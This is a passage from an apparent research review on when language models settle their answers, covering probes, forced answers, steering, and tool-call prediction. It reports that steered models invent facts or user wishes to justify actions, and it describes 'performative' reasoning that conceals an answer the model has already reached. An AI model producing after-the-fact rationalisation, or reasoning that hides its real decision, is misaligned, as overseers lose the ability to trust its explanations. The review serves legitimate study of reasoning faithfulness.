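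The same fact can invalidate an experiment. If a researcher cuts a greedy run at ten points and lets the model continue greedily from each, every continuation reproduces the rest of the original run, so all ten end in the same answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* that this would happen with any greedy run, so the matching answers are not evidence that the model decided before the first cut. Forced answering avoids the problem because the added instruction changes the text.

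In practice, even the prediction can fail. Thinking Machines asked a model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When Thinking Machines made the computation independent of how many requests the server was processing, all 1,000 replies were the same. It would be odd to conclude that the model decided on the wording in advance on the modified server but not on the ordinary one.

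A forecast is more informative if it takes much less computation than the run itself. If a linear probe can predict the result of a long calculation, the activations must already contain something closely related to the result in an easily readable form. That is a finding about the model, although the probe may have detected only a leaning that the rest of the calculation could overturn.

### Heads or tails

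Random sampling can settle a choice that the model's activations left open. Suppose a user tells a model to pick heads or tails, and the model gives each a probability of 50%. At temperature 1, the activations before the random draw don't favor either word, so there is no choice until one of them is added to the text.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a similar case, the game of twenty questions. A person asked to think of an object would normally pick one and stick to it, but a model given the same instruction does not commit to one. At the end, it produces an object that fits the answers it has given.

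Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested whether models told to make a secret choice actually make one, using Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt listed ten numbered options and told the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run then had the same text, so any choice already made had to be the same in every run. But when Shkolnikov asked the models which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across the ten.

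In a comparison condition, the prompt stated the secret choice, for instance option 8. The models then gave that option a probability of about 99.9%, and when Shkolnikov asked for the value listed under it, both models were right in all 160 cases. In another version, the program drew an option at random according to the model's probabilities and left it in the text, and the models' later answers matched it about 99% of the time. So the models could reliably keep a choice once it was in the text. A model that writes private reasoning before "DONE" could record a choice there, and the argument from identical text would no longer apply.

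Real models rarely split heads and tails evenly. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, asked seven models to simulate a fair coin toss, 50 times each at temperature 1 and without written reasoning. With English prompts, GPT 5.1 chose heads 84% of the time and Grok 4 Fast 34%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same side every time. With Chinese prompts, GPT 5.1 chose heads 54% of the time.

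Always guessing "heads" for GPT 5.1 in English would have been right in 42 of the 50 runs, but no probe could have identified the other eight in advance. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer was predictable and available before the draw. Whether a fixed habit counts as a decision is partly a question of wording, but the random draw made no observable difference to Claude's answer.

A single sampled token can also matter in the middle of a long reasoning text. *Forking Fast* (2026) reports that the outcome forecast tends to stay stable over long stretches and change sharply at a few points, sometimes after only one token.

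On an easy factual question, all five claims may hold at once. Suppose a capable model reasons for a paragraph about the capital of France. Its answer is predictable, it says "Paris" if forced to answer at any point, and it would probably still say "Paris" after an inserted sentence in favour of Lyon. If a researcher replaced the activations for "France" with those for "Italy" and the answer changed to "Rome", that would support the causal claim too. We could then reasonably say that the model had decided before it began to reason, and it would hardly matter which of the five meanings we intended.

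### A false correction in the middle of the reasoning

In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the meanings give opposite results. They gave math problems to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. Every 512 tokens, they forced an answer in a copy of the run while the original continued. In 379 runs, the forced answer was correct at at least one check in the first 2,048 tokens. The researchers used the first such check in each run, regardless of how the run ended. If they had used only successful runs, correct answers would have seemed more likely to last than they were.

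At 90 of these points, the researchers inserted a false correction into the reasoning. It was worded as if the model had found its own mistake, and it gave a wrong number as the correct answer. At 60 of them, the number was the wrong answer the model had given most often in other runs on the same problem. At the other 30, it was the correct answer plus one. The researchers then made the model answer immediately and, separately, let it continue.

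| | Without the false correction | With the false correction |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-now answer correct | 100% | 32.2% |
| Final answer correct | 94.4% | 93.6% |

When the model was made to answer immediately after the insertion, it gave the planted number 64.4% of the time, but only 5.0% of the runs that were allowed to continue ended with that number. A researcher relying on forced answers would have concluded that the model had usually abandoned the correct answer, even though the outcome forecast barely changed.

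Zhou and colleagues use "commitment" for the probability that the stop-now answer is correct and "verdict" for the probability that the final answer will be correct. For correct answers, these correspond to the stop-now answer and the outcome forecast. The names can mislead because a commitment ordinarily lasts, but here the "commitment" collapsed while the "verdict" stayed steady.

The stop-now answer may have changed so much because the model had to answer right after a sentence that named a number, with no room to check it, and could have copied that number. A control supports this reading. When the researchers inserted a sentence saying only that the answer was wrong, without offering another, 91.7% of the stop-now answers were still correct. Saying the answer was wrong had little effect on its own, so most of the change seems to have come from naming an alternative.

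The stop-now answer is a fairly stable measurement, but it also depends on how a researcher elicits it. When Zhou and colleagues cut 160 runs short without an instruction to answer, the model gave no answer in 69% of them. In the rest, the unforced and forced answers were both right or both wrong 85.7% of the time. Accuracy was similar whether the model's forced answer was its most likely one or a random draw.

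The final answers were robust to this false correction, but that does not show that the model kept an earlier decision. It may have solved the problem again, since the question and all the earlier working were still in the text, and a model that can solve a problem once can often do so again. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could delete the earlier working and check whether the answers are just as robust. The experiment also covers only one small model, one subject and one wording of the correction.

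Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested robustness more broadly in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They took correct reasoning texts from nine models and interfered with each at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. They inserted material such as a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia or random characters. The model then continued each altered text eight times. In most conditions, at least five of the eight continuations still reached a correct answer for nearly all problems. Early interference did more damage than late, and smaller models were generally more vulnerable.

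Recovery could more than double the length of the reasoning, which suggests that the models often did substantial new work. The experiment also used only problems that every model could solve, so solving them again was realistic. One of the more harmful changes was a paraphrase that kept the meaning of the reasoning, so an answer that survives a false statement can still be vulnerable to a change of style. The paraphrase removed phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", which seem to help models notice mistakes.

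*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found less favourable results. Models could recognise unhelpful thoughts when asked, but struggled to recover when the same thoughts appeared in their own reasoning. Larger models were more easily distracted than smaller ones by short, irrelevant insertions. The amount of sound reasoning before the insertion may explain part of the difference, since von Recum and colleagues also found early interference more harmful. Whatever the explanation, neither a model nor an answer has a single level of robustness.

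### Measuring when a yes-or-no answer settles

Zhang and colleagues developed a measure of settling that needs neither a trained probe nor a forced reply. At each point in a run, they calculate how likely the model is to continue with a chosen wording of "yes" and how likely it is to continue with a chosen wording of "no". The measure is the difference between the logarithms:

δ = log P(wording of "yes" | text so far) − log P(wording of "no" | text so far)

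In effect, δ measures which answer the model would give if it had to stop now, and how confidently. It is positive when the model favours "yes" and negative when it favours "no". Suppose that, halfway through a calculation, the model gives the continuation "Verdict: yes" a probability of 0.0001 and "Verdict: no" a probability of 0.002. Both are unlikely because the calculation is unfinished, but "no" is 20 times as likely as "yes", so δ is about −3.0. If these were the only two options, "no" would have a probability of about 95%.

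A run counts as settled from the first token at which the measure favours the model's eventual answer, δ has an absolute value of at least 2 (equivalent to a probability of 88%), and the favoured answer does not change again before it appears in the text. The lead is the number of tokens from that point until the answer appears.

The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a small model, with greedy decoding. In the basic task, the model had to determine whether the sum of four numbers was even. It filled in a five-line template: the sum of the first two numbers, the sum of the other two, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". One variant reworded the prompt and the labels, and another replaced "yes" and "no" with "affirmative" and "negative". In a separate task, the model had to determine whether one pair of numbers had a larger sum than another. The researchers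 later repeated all four versions with more strictly controlled templates.

| Task | Runs | Average token at which the answer appears | Average lead | Average lead in the stricter replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd | 96 | 43.1 | 17.4 tokens | 3.5 tokens |
| Even or odd, reworded prompt | 96 | 53.8 | 19.7 tokens | 4.7 tokens |
| Even or odd, "affirmative" or "negative" | 96 | 41.3 | 17.2 tokens | 4.2 tokens |
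| Comparison of two sums | 64 | 36.6 | 31.1 tokens | 13.7 tokens |

In every version, the measure settled before the answer appeared. Raising the threshold from 2 to 8 shortened this lead to between 14 and 21 tokens in the main experiment. The measure also settled before the answer in three other models. Zhang and colleagues do not conclude that the text written after the settling point is unfaithful or has no effect.

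For the even-or-odd tasks, the template suggests a modest reading of these leads. Only the final "yes" or "no" counted as the answer, but the model had already written "even" or "odd" on the line above. A reader would therefore have known the answer a few tokens early, and the leads in the stricter replication are about that long. In the main experiment, the median lead on these tasks was nine or ten tokens, roughly the distance from the total to the answer. The typical run may therefore have settled once the model had written the total, as one would expect if it were working the answer out step by step.

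The comparison task gives better evidence of an early preference. There the measure usually settled about five tokens into the reply, before the model had written out both sums. One can often tell which of two sums is larger without calculating either exactly, whereas the parity of a sum depends on every number in it. The shorter lead in the replication is a reason for caution here too.

The measure tracks the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. On the comparison task, the model was wrong in 10 of 64 runs. In two of those runs, it never settled on an answer. In the other eight, it settled on its wrong answer an average of 18.6 tokens before writing it, and a definition that required a correct answer would have missed these decisions.

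The settling point is known only after a run has ended, so the researchers also tried a simple rule that uses only the text so far and stops as soon as δ is at least 2 in size and its last three available values favour the same answer. On the even-or-odd tasks, this rule stopped almost immediately and matched the final answer only 51% or 52% of the time, which is about chance. On the comparison task, it matched the final answer 95% of the time.

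The measure could therefore strongly favour an answer early in an even-or-odd run for no good reason. If that answer matched the final one by chance and the measure kept favouring it, the run counted as settled from near the start. Such runs probably help explain why the average lead was so much longer than the median. Rules tuned on other runs did better in the stricter replication, matching the final answer in about 90% to 100% of new runs. On the even-or-odd tasks, however, they did not identify an answer until at least 65% of the reply was complete.

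On the basic even-or-odd task, the favoured answer switched between "yes" and "no" about four times per run on average, even though greedy decoding made the final answer predictable in principle from the first token.

The result also depends on the researchers' choice of wordings. A wording's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so length and phrasing affect δ. Zhang and colleagues compared the full final line with the bare words "yes" and "no", or their equivalents. The two versions of δ were almost perfectly correlated, but with the reworded prompt the two favoured different answers at 11% of the points tested. Any later change in the favoured answer delays settling, so even one such disagreement could move the settling point by many tokens.

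A linear probe could recover δ from the activations at layer 21, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 when the training and test runs came from the same version of the task. The correlation fell to 0.44 when the probe was trained on two versions of the even-or-odd task and tested on the reworded prompt. A probe trained on all three versions did well on each, so the information was still there, but a direction learned from some formats may not track the answer in another.

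Finally, the researchers steered the model at layer 24 and recalculated δ. At the greatest strength, δ moved the intended way in 68% of cases, by an average of 0.115. Its average distance from zero was about 2.58, so the favoured answer changed in only 1.6% of cases. No final answer changed in a small test with complete replies. A shift of less than a twentieth of that distance could hardly have changed many answers, whatever the direction's normal role. The result therefore shows that the direction can affect δ slightly, but leaves open whether it helps produce the answer. As a stronger test, Zhang and colleagues suggest systematically replacing or removing activations before and after the settling point and comparing the effects.

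## Signals found before the reasoning begins

In two studies from 2026, researchers probed models at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Cox and colleagues tried to predict the model's answers to yes-or-no questions, and Esakkiraja and colleagues tried to predict whether a model would use a tool, such as a weather service. In both studies a linear probe predicted the outcome well, and steering along the probe's direction often changed it. Both teams interpret this as evidence that a model can decide before it reasons.

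### Predicting answers to yes-or-no questions

Cox and colleagues tested five small models, two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and three of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion). All five were trained to follow instructions but, unlike newer reasoning models, not to reason at length before answering. Each prompt gave four worked examples with short reasoning, asked a new question and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The probe read the activation at the final colon. The researchers shuffled the (A) and (B) labels so that a probe could not succeed by predicting a letter. For each task, they built the probe from 500 questions and tested it on another 500.

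| Task | Example | Average accuracy without reasoning | Average accuracy with reasoning | AUC of the probe, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | Is anything out of place in a sentence about an iPhone at Iwo Jima? | 78.4% | 79.6% | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Social judgement | Is "keeping things clean" appropriate? | 85.8% | 85.6% | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Sports | Is "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" plausible? | 72.2% | 81.5% | 0.81 to 0.96 |
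| Logical deduction | Given two clues about the order of three books, is the black book leftmost? | 68.6% | 78.2% | 0.69 to 0.88 |

On the anachronism and social questions, probes applied at the colon predicted the answers almost perfectly. They could not have done so if random sampling during the reasoning had often changed the answers. The prompts therefore almost entirely determined the answers on these two tasks, whether or not the models had worked them out by the colon.

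The probes did worst on logical deduction. Cox and colleagues expected this, because written reasoning helps most on that task and the models presumably work out the answer as they write. Their explanation is plausible for puzzles that require combining several clues, but the accuracy figures give it only limited support. Reasoning raised average accuracy by 9.7 points on logical deduction and by nearly as much, 9.4 points, on sports, where the probes did much better.

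Within logical deduction, the pattern reverses. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning (24 points) and had the highest AUC (0.88), while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest AUC (0.69). If useful reasoning made answers harder to predict, the 9B model should have had the lower AUC of the two. Perhaps the 2B model, which was right only 62% of the time, answered more erratically.

The researchers also tested how much the answers depended on the reasoning text. For each model and task, they took 50 runs with a correct answer, replaced the reasoning with three dots and made the model answer. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, no more than 20% of answers changed. Both exceptions were on the sports task, where 52% of answers changed for Gemma 2 9B and 32% for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Replacing the reasoning with dots amounts to forcing the model to answer at the very start, so most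 of these answers were already available before the reasoning.

That was true even for logical deduction, where the probes were weakest. An answer can evidently be available even if a linear probe can't easily read it at the colon, because the model runs through its layers several more times before it has to answer. The test used only correct answers, though, which probably favours the easier questions.

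In a second test, OpenAI's GPT-5 made small edits to the original reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. This changed the anachronism answers in 52% to 78% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 10% to 54% on the other three tasks. So the anachronism task, one of the two with almost perfect probes, also had the answers that were easiest to overturn. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as formed before the reasoning but "held defeasibly", meaning that the reasoning can still change them. If a decision is a commitment that survives contrary arguments, the models had mostly not decided.

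### Pushing a model towards the wrong answer

For the steering experiment, Cox and colleagues chose questions that a model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the wrong answer. They used the layer where the probe had done best and raised the steering strength in steps of 2, up to 20. They report that the model's answer flipped in over 50% of cases.

The probe's direction flipped more answers than random directions of equal length for every model and every task. The gap was widest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly because random directions had less effect on these larger models. This comparison is better evidence than a flip rate of 50% alone, because a model too disturbed to reason might guess, and on a balanced yes-or-no task a guess is wrong half the time. The flip rate for random directions did level off at roughly 50%.

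The comparison was slightly uneven because the researchers tried the random directions on 50 questions per task whether or not the model had first answered them correctly. Wrong answers are probably less stable than right ones, so this should have made the random directions look more effective, which if anything strengthens the result. A bigger problem is that strong steering produced many replies with no readable answer. The researchers left these out and often had to stop well before the maximum strength, so the flip rates at high strengths cover only the readable replies.

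The steered reasoning was faulty in at least two ways. In some replies, the model invented a premise that supported the wrong answer. Asked whether "telling on people" is appropriate, a steered Qwen 2.5 1.5B equated it with whistleblowing, described whistleblowing as commendable and answered "yes". In others, the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow. A steered Gemma 2 2B correctly restated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then labeled the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

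Many replies had both faults. The researchers had another model, GPT-5-mini, classify the steered replies and later reclassify a random 200 of them to check its consistency. It gave the same label both times in 81.5% of cases. In the first round, it labelled 47 of the 200 as having only invented premises, 40 as having only a conclusion that did not follow, and 108 as having both. It labelled the other five as sound reasoning, which must be wrong because every answer in the sample was incorrect. Replies with both faults became more common as the steering grew stronger, which would be expected if steering gradually broke the model's ability to reason.

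Cox and colleagues use the two cleaner kinds of fault to answer two objections. The first is that steering merely damages the model. They argue that inventing a premise to fit the wrong answer requires intact reasoning. The second is that steering changes the reasoning, which then changes the answer, so the probe's direction need not represent an answer. They point to replies like the one about limes, in which the written reasoning still supported the right answer, so steering must have changed the answer without going through the text.

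The response to the first objection is fairly convincing for the replies it covers. The response to the second has a gap, because the steering continued while Gemma wrote its final answer, and a push towards "no" at that point could produce "no" after any reasoning. The limes reply would then show the effect of a late push and would not be evidence of a decision made before the first word. The whistleblowing reply doesn't help either, because its answer follows from the altered text, as expected if the objection is right. A researcher could separate these possibilities by steering only at the colon.

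Cox and colleagues concede that the direction may not represent anything like "my answer is no". They applied the logit lens to the direction to see which tokens it would make more likely. Many were gibberish, but the readable ones included "impossible" for anachronisms and "unacceptable" and "inappropriate" for the social questions. They think the direction encodes a general concept such as "implausible", and argue that such a concept can reasonably be called the model's answer whenever an observer could infer the answer from it.

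How strongly an early signal suggests that the model has already decided depends on the task. The anachronism question requires little more than noticing that an iPhone could not have been at Iwo Jima, so a model that represents "impossible" at the colon has already done most of the reasoning. In the sports task, a sentence may only sound odd at first, and the model could judge it plausible or implausible once it recalls which sport the player plays. A signal for "sounds odd" would predict the answer fairly well there, even if the model had not yet decided.

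Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on one reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The AUC was above 0.9 for anachronisms and considerably lower on the other tasks. Steering changed barely more answers than random directions did, even for anachronisms. The researchers suspect that reasoning models mostly work out their answers in the reasoning text, because their training rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers. They also say their steering method may be too weak for such models.

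They nevertheless expect reasoning models to sometimes justify answers chosen in advance. Rederiving an answer that is almost certainly right wastes limited computing time, and a model that makes a mistake halfway through may do better to return to its first answer than to continue from the mistake. This argument about incentives is sensible, but results from the only reasoning model in the study give it little support.

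Independent work gives some support for this in models of the older kind. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* found a direction in three model families that tracks how correct the model rates each answer option and can be read around the end of that option. Steering along this direction made models invent reasoning for whichever option the researchers chose. Such after-the-fact reasoning was less common on questions that require step-by-step mathematics, which fits the probes' weaker performance on logical deduction.

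### Predicting whether a model will use a tool

Esakkiraja and colleagues studied two models trained to reason at length, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and predicted their actions rather than their answers. The prompt lists functions the model may call, such as one that returns the weather for a given place, and then gives a user's request. The model reasons and then either writes a function call or replies in ordinary text. The requests came from When2Call, which tests whether models recognise when they should not call a tool, and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL).

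For both models, probes at the last token of the prompt predicted the action with an AUC above 0.90. The AUC was lower about 5% to 10% of the way into the reasoning and recovered towards the end. The best probes used middle to late layers.

The dip is some evidence against the simple idea that the model decides at the prompt and carries the decision along from token to token, but it doesn't rule it out. Models tend to restate the request early in their reasoning, and the activation at a given word may mostly concern that word. Later tokens can still draw on the prompt through attention, so the decision could remain in the prompt's activations while becoming harder to read from those at later tokens.

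The researchers also compared the first reading with the last one, taken where the reasoning ends. The two agreed in more than 80% of runs. This doesn't by itself show that an early decision persists, because two good probes would agree about that often anyway. If each were right 90% of the time and their errors were unrelated, both would be right in 81% of runs and both wrong in 1%. Since there are only two possible actions, they would agree in 82% of runs. In the remaining runs, fewer than a fifth, either one of the probes was wrong or the reasoning changed the outcome.

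Esakkiraja and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS 20B, the reasoning model whose answers Cox and colleagues had found hard to predict on three of four tasks. Its tool calls were strongly predictable from the prompt at both medium and high reasoning effort, and the dip appeared again. Evidently, how much researchers can predict before the reasoning begins depends on what they try to predict, not only on how the model was trained.

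The researchers tried steering on 100 test examples in each direction, to turn calls into ordinary replies and ordinary replies into calls.

| Model | Requests | Strength | Flipped when pushed towards a call | Flipped when pushed away from a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 12 | 62% | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 12 | 53% | 26% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 12 | 21% | 11% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 30 | 79% | 58% |

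Pushing the model along a control direction unrelated to tool calls flipped no decisions, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the flips. The highest flip rates, for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, came from a push two and a half times as strong as the others, so they do not show that its decisions were easier to change on BFCL than on When2Call.

In all eight conditions, the model's unsteered reasoning was longer, on average, for requests where steering flipped the decision than for those where it did not. For example, when the researchers steered Qwen3-4B towards a call on When2Call, the unsteered reasoning averaged 420 tokens for the requests that flipped and 158 for those that did not. Longer reasoning may mean that the right action was less obvious, in which case steering mostly changed decisions that were already close. Or it may only have given the steering more tokens to act on.

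Esakkiraja and colleagues then tested whether the steered reasoning argued against the steering or rationalized it. Two other language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compared each steered reply with the unsteered one and chose the best of six descriptions. They agreed in 62% to 93% of cases, depending on the condition. The table counts only the flips on which they agreed, totaled across both steered models and both sets of requests.

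| Main change in the steered reply | Pushed towards a call (161 flips) | Pushed away from a call (88 flips) |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, default values or wishes of the user | 108 | 4 |
| Noticed an obstacle and dismissed it on weak grounds | 48 | 0 |
| Hesitated at much greater length | 0 | 29 |
| Wavered between the two actions | 4 | 32 |
| Argued fluently for the new action | 1 | 23 |

The paper concludes that the reasoning often rationalises the new decision. That fits the cases where steering pushed the model towards a function call well, but hardly fits those where it pushed the model away from one. The actions themselves may explain the difference. If a user has left out something that a function requires, the model can't write a valid call without making up a value. Making up a value is then part of the new action, so it would appear whether the model decided before the reasoning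 or during it. The researchers also told the two judging models which way the steering had pushed, which could have biased their choices.

When steering pushes the model away from a tool call, its reasoning often seems to affect the decision, even though the reasoning is poor. In one example, a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton. At the prompt, the probe gave a tool call a probability of 0.9992, and without steering Qwen3-4B made the call after five sentences. With steering, it wrote nearly three times as much. It cited the example "New York, NY" in the function's description, raised the lack of a state in the user's request as a possible problem, and ended by asking for more details. Steering seems to have introduced doubts that led the model not to make the call. If the decision had been complete at the prompt, reversing it should not have required this extra reasoning.

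In another case, a user asked for the weather in Quintana Roo, a Mexican state. The steered model wrote at length about whether the function accepted states or only cities, then made the same call as it had without steering. Esakkiraja and colleagues take cases like this as a sign that visible reasoning may have little effect on the action. But the model did find a reason to go ahead, which was that the function's own example was a national park, so one could equally say that the reasoning resolved the question.

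### What the prompt alone gives away

In one When2Call example, the user asked for the name and version of an application. The prompt listed four functions, two for changing access permissions and two for retrieving projects and analyses. The probe put the probability of a tool call below one in a hundred million, and the model did not call a tool. Anyone who read the prompt would have predicted the same, because none of the functions could supply the information. The probe may have detected a decision not to call a tool, or it may have detected only that the listed functions did not match the request.

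The yes-or-no questions have the same weakness. A sentence that puts an iPhone in the Second World War gives away its answer, and a classifier could score well just by learning that modern devices don't belong in historical events. To find out how much of a probe's success comes from such cues, researchers can train a second classifier on the text alone, with the same labels. Neither study appears to include this comparison. If the text classifier did as well as the probe, the high AUC would not show that the model had computed anything beyond the content of the question. If the probe did clearly better, the model must have computed something more by the end of the prompt, though that could still be only a leaning.

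The figures from Cox and colleagues rule out the simplest version of this worry, that the probe merely detects the correct answer. Qwen 2.5 3B was right on 79% of the anachronism questions. A classifier using only the correct answers would have predicted the model's answers with an AUC of about 0.79, assuming that the errors were spread evenly over "yes" and "no". The probe reached 0.996, so it must have predicted most of the model's errors too. A text classifier trained on the model's own answers might also learn to predict those errors, so it would still be worth comparing the probe with one.

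Activations that predict tool calls may just reflect what the request is about. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) accept this possibility for their own results in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, which compared activations with text on BFCL, the source of half of Esakkiraja and colleagues' requests. They tried to identify which tool a request needs, not whether the model will call one. A separate program given only the user's request identified the tool about as well as the model's activations did. On a harder set with ten similar tools, the program did better than the activations of two of the three models.

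They also found that a probe predicted the next call better than controls with shuffled labels even in a set of airline requests, where all the tools share one topic. When they steered once, at the last token of the prompt, the model named the tool they had chosen in 56% to 78% of pairs of tools, depending on the model. Random directions of the same length switched the tool in at most three of 210 pairs. Steering only once avoids the main problem with the steering in the other two studies. But these models named the tool without reasoning first, so the result does not show whether an early choice would have lasted through several hundred tokens of reasoning.

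A signal about the request can even conflict with what the model does. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model needs a tool, meaning that it fails the task without one. At the last token of the prompt, the probes' AUC was 0.89 to 0.96 in six models. Much of this could come from the wording, because the researchers designed the tasks to differ in difficulty. Some involved ordinary multiplication, and others involved arithmetic with numbers in the trillions. The AUC stayed at 0.83 or more among tasks of the same difficulty level, but each level still mixed 15 or more kinds of task.

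Yet the models called tools whether they needed them or not. On 750 easy tasks, Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls. Sun and colleagues describe this as a failure to act on what the models already know. If they are right, the activations clearly indicated that no tool was needed even when the model went on to call one, so that signal was not the model's decision. Esakkiraja and colleagues trained their probes on what the models did, which is the right target. But if a model usually calls tools when, and only when, it needs them, a probe trained on its actions could be detecting the need instead.

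In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) made the missing comparison, between a probe and a classifier that saw only the text, on a similar choice. An assistant following a conversation between several people has to decide, at a given moment, whether to speak or stay silent. They used Qwen3-8B, a larger relative of Qwen3-4B. It can answer with or without reasoning, and they also trained a version of it to decide at once. They made the comparison in each case.

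| Version of the model | Where the probe reads | AUC of the probe | AUC from the text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons first | Before the reasoning | 0.664 | 0.631 |
| Reasons first | After the reasoning | 0.976 | not given |
| Trained to decide at once | End of the prompt | 0.997 | 0.621 |

Before the reasoning, the probe did only slightly better than the text classifier, and the difference was within the margin of error. Without that comparison, 0.664 could look like a weak sign of an early decision. The last row shows that the method can detect a decision at the end of the prompt when one exists, though in that version the decision is the next token. Mendi and Bent conclude that the reasoning model forms its decision as it reasons.

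The model's behaviour supports them. With its reasoning switched off, the original Qwen3-8B spoke at 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23% when it reasoned first. The reading after the reasoning is weaker evidence because, as Mendi and Bent point out, the text may by then state or imply the decision, and the probe could be picking it up from there.

This result can't be assumed to hold for tool calls. The conversations were synthetic, and it is much harder to judge from the text when to speak up than whether any function on a short list fits a request. On When2Call and BFCL, a text classifier might score almost as high as the probe simply because the prompt makes the action obvious. The comparison would then not show whether the model had decided at the prompt, because a model that had not decided would produce the same pair of scores as one that had. A better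 test would use requests that look alike but lead the model to different actions.

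## When the answer settles during the reasoning

A probe at the end of the prompt gives one reading, before reasoning that may run to thousands of tokens. To track the answer during that reasoning, researchers repeat the reading at many points in the text. Boppana and colleagues did this with two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, and compared the results on two sets of four-option questions. The easier set, MMLU-Redux, covers 57 subjects, and many of its questions mainly require recalling a fact. The harder set, GPQA-Diamond, has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

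### Three readings of the same unfinished text

At each point, the researchers predicted the model's final answer in three ways. They forced the model to answer, and they applied their probe, which pools the activations of all the tokens so far. They also had a second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the question and the unfinished reasoning and either name the option the first model seemed likely to choose or abstain.

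The probe, which pooled activations across tokens, predicted R1's eventual answer on MMLU-Redux with 88% accuracy, averaged over all positions in R1's texts. A linear probe that used only the current token was 32% accurate, barely above the chance level of about 28%. So when a single-token probe can't predict the answer partway through a text, the answer may still be in the activations of other tokens.

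As a control, the researchers trained the pooling probe on random labels, and it did no better than chance. They take this as evidence that the probe reads the answer from the model rather than working it out itself. But no probe can predict random labels on new questions, so the result would have been the same either way. A classifier given only the words of the question would have been a more informative control, especially since the better probes beat chance while R1 was still processing the question.

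### The gap between the activations and the text

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, and the reading model caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out.

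The measure compares how fast the probe's accuracy and the reading model's accuracy rise. If the probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 95% over the whole text and the reading model's rises from 30% to 90%, the increases are 15 and 60 percentage points, so the gap is about 45 points.

| Model and questions | Gap between probe and reading model | Gap between forced answers and reading model |
|---|---|---|
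| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is large for R1 and much smaller for GPT-OSS. The measure compares rates, so a probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the reading model throughout would score zero. A score near zero therefore means that the text and the activations become more informative at the same pace, not that the answer settles late.

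The gap also depends on the reading model's instructions. The researchers told it not to solve the question, to treat mere discussion of an option as neutral, and to abstain until the wording leaned towards one answer. These instructions make sense for testing what can be learned from the text, but they hold the reading model back most on easy questions. R1 gets most of those right, so anyone who knows the correct answer can usually predict R1's answer before it starts writing. Gemini could presumably have answered many of them too, but it was told not to, while the probe had no such restriction.

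Without the instruction, the reading model would probably have started high on MMLU-Redux, and the gap would have shrunk even though R1 was the same. On GPQA-Diamond, the reading model's own knowledge would have helped less. So the instruction probably produces part of the difference between easy and hard questions. Some delay is also unavoidable, because a text that opens by restating the question can't yet indicate an answer, even if the model writing it is hiding nothing.

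The forced answers do not depend on the reading model, and they were also accurate much earlier on MMLU-Redux than on GPQA-Diamond. The claim that models can answer easy questions early is therefore well supported. It is less clear whether their reasoning hides this or just takes a while to state the answer.

### What backtracking indicates

Reasoning models often write things like "wait" or "no, that's wrong". If they wrote these just as often when the answer had long been fixed, the words wouldn't reflect real reconsideration. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark every step where R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. They separated out the 215 of 522 runs on MMLU-Redux in which the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout.

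These steady runs had 0.020 changes of course per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. Such changes were therefore about half as common in steady runs, a weaker result than the abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in runs with large shifts in the probe. A "wait" is some, but not strong, evidence that the answer is still open.

The timing is even less clear. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, a reconsideration was about twice as likely in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's output as in other stretches. This pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and it changed considerably with the length of the window and the threshold for a large shift.

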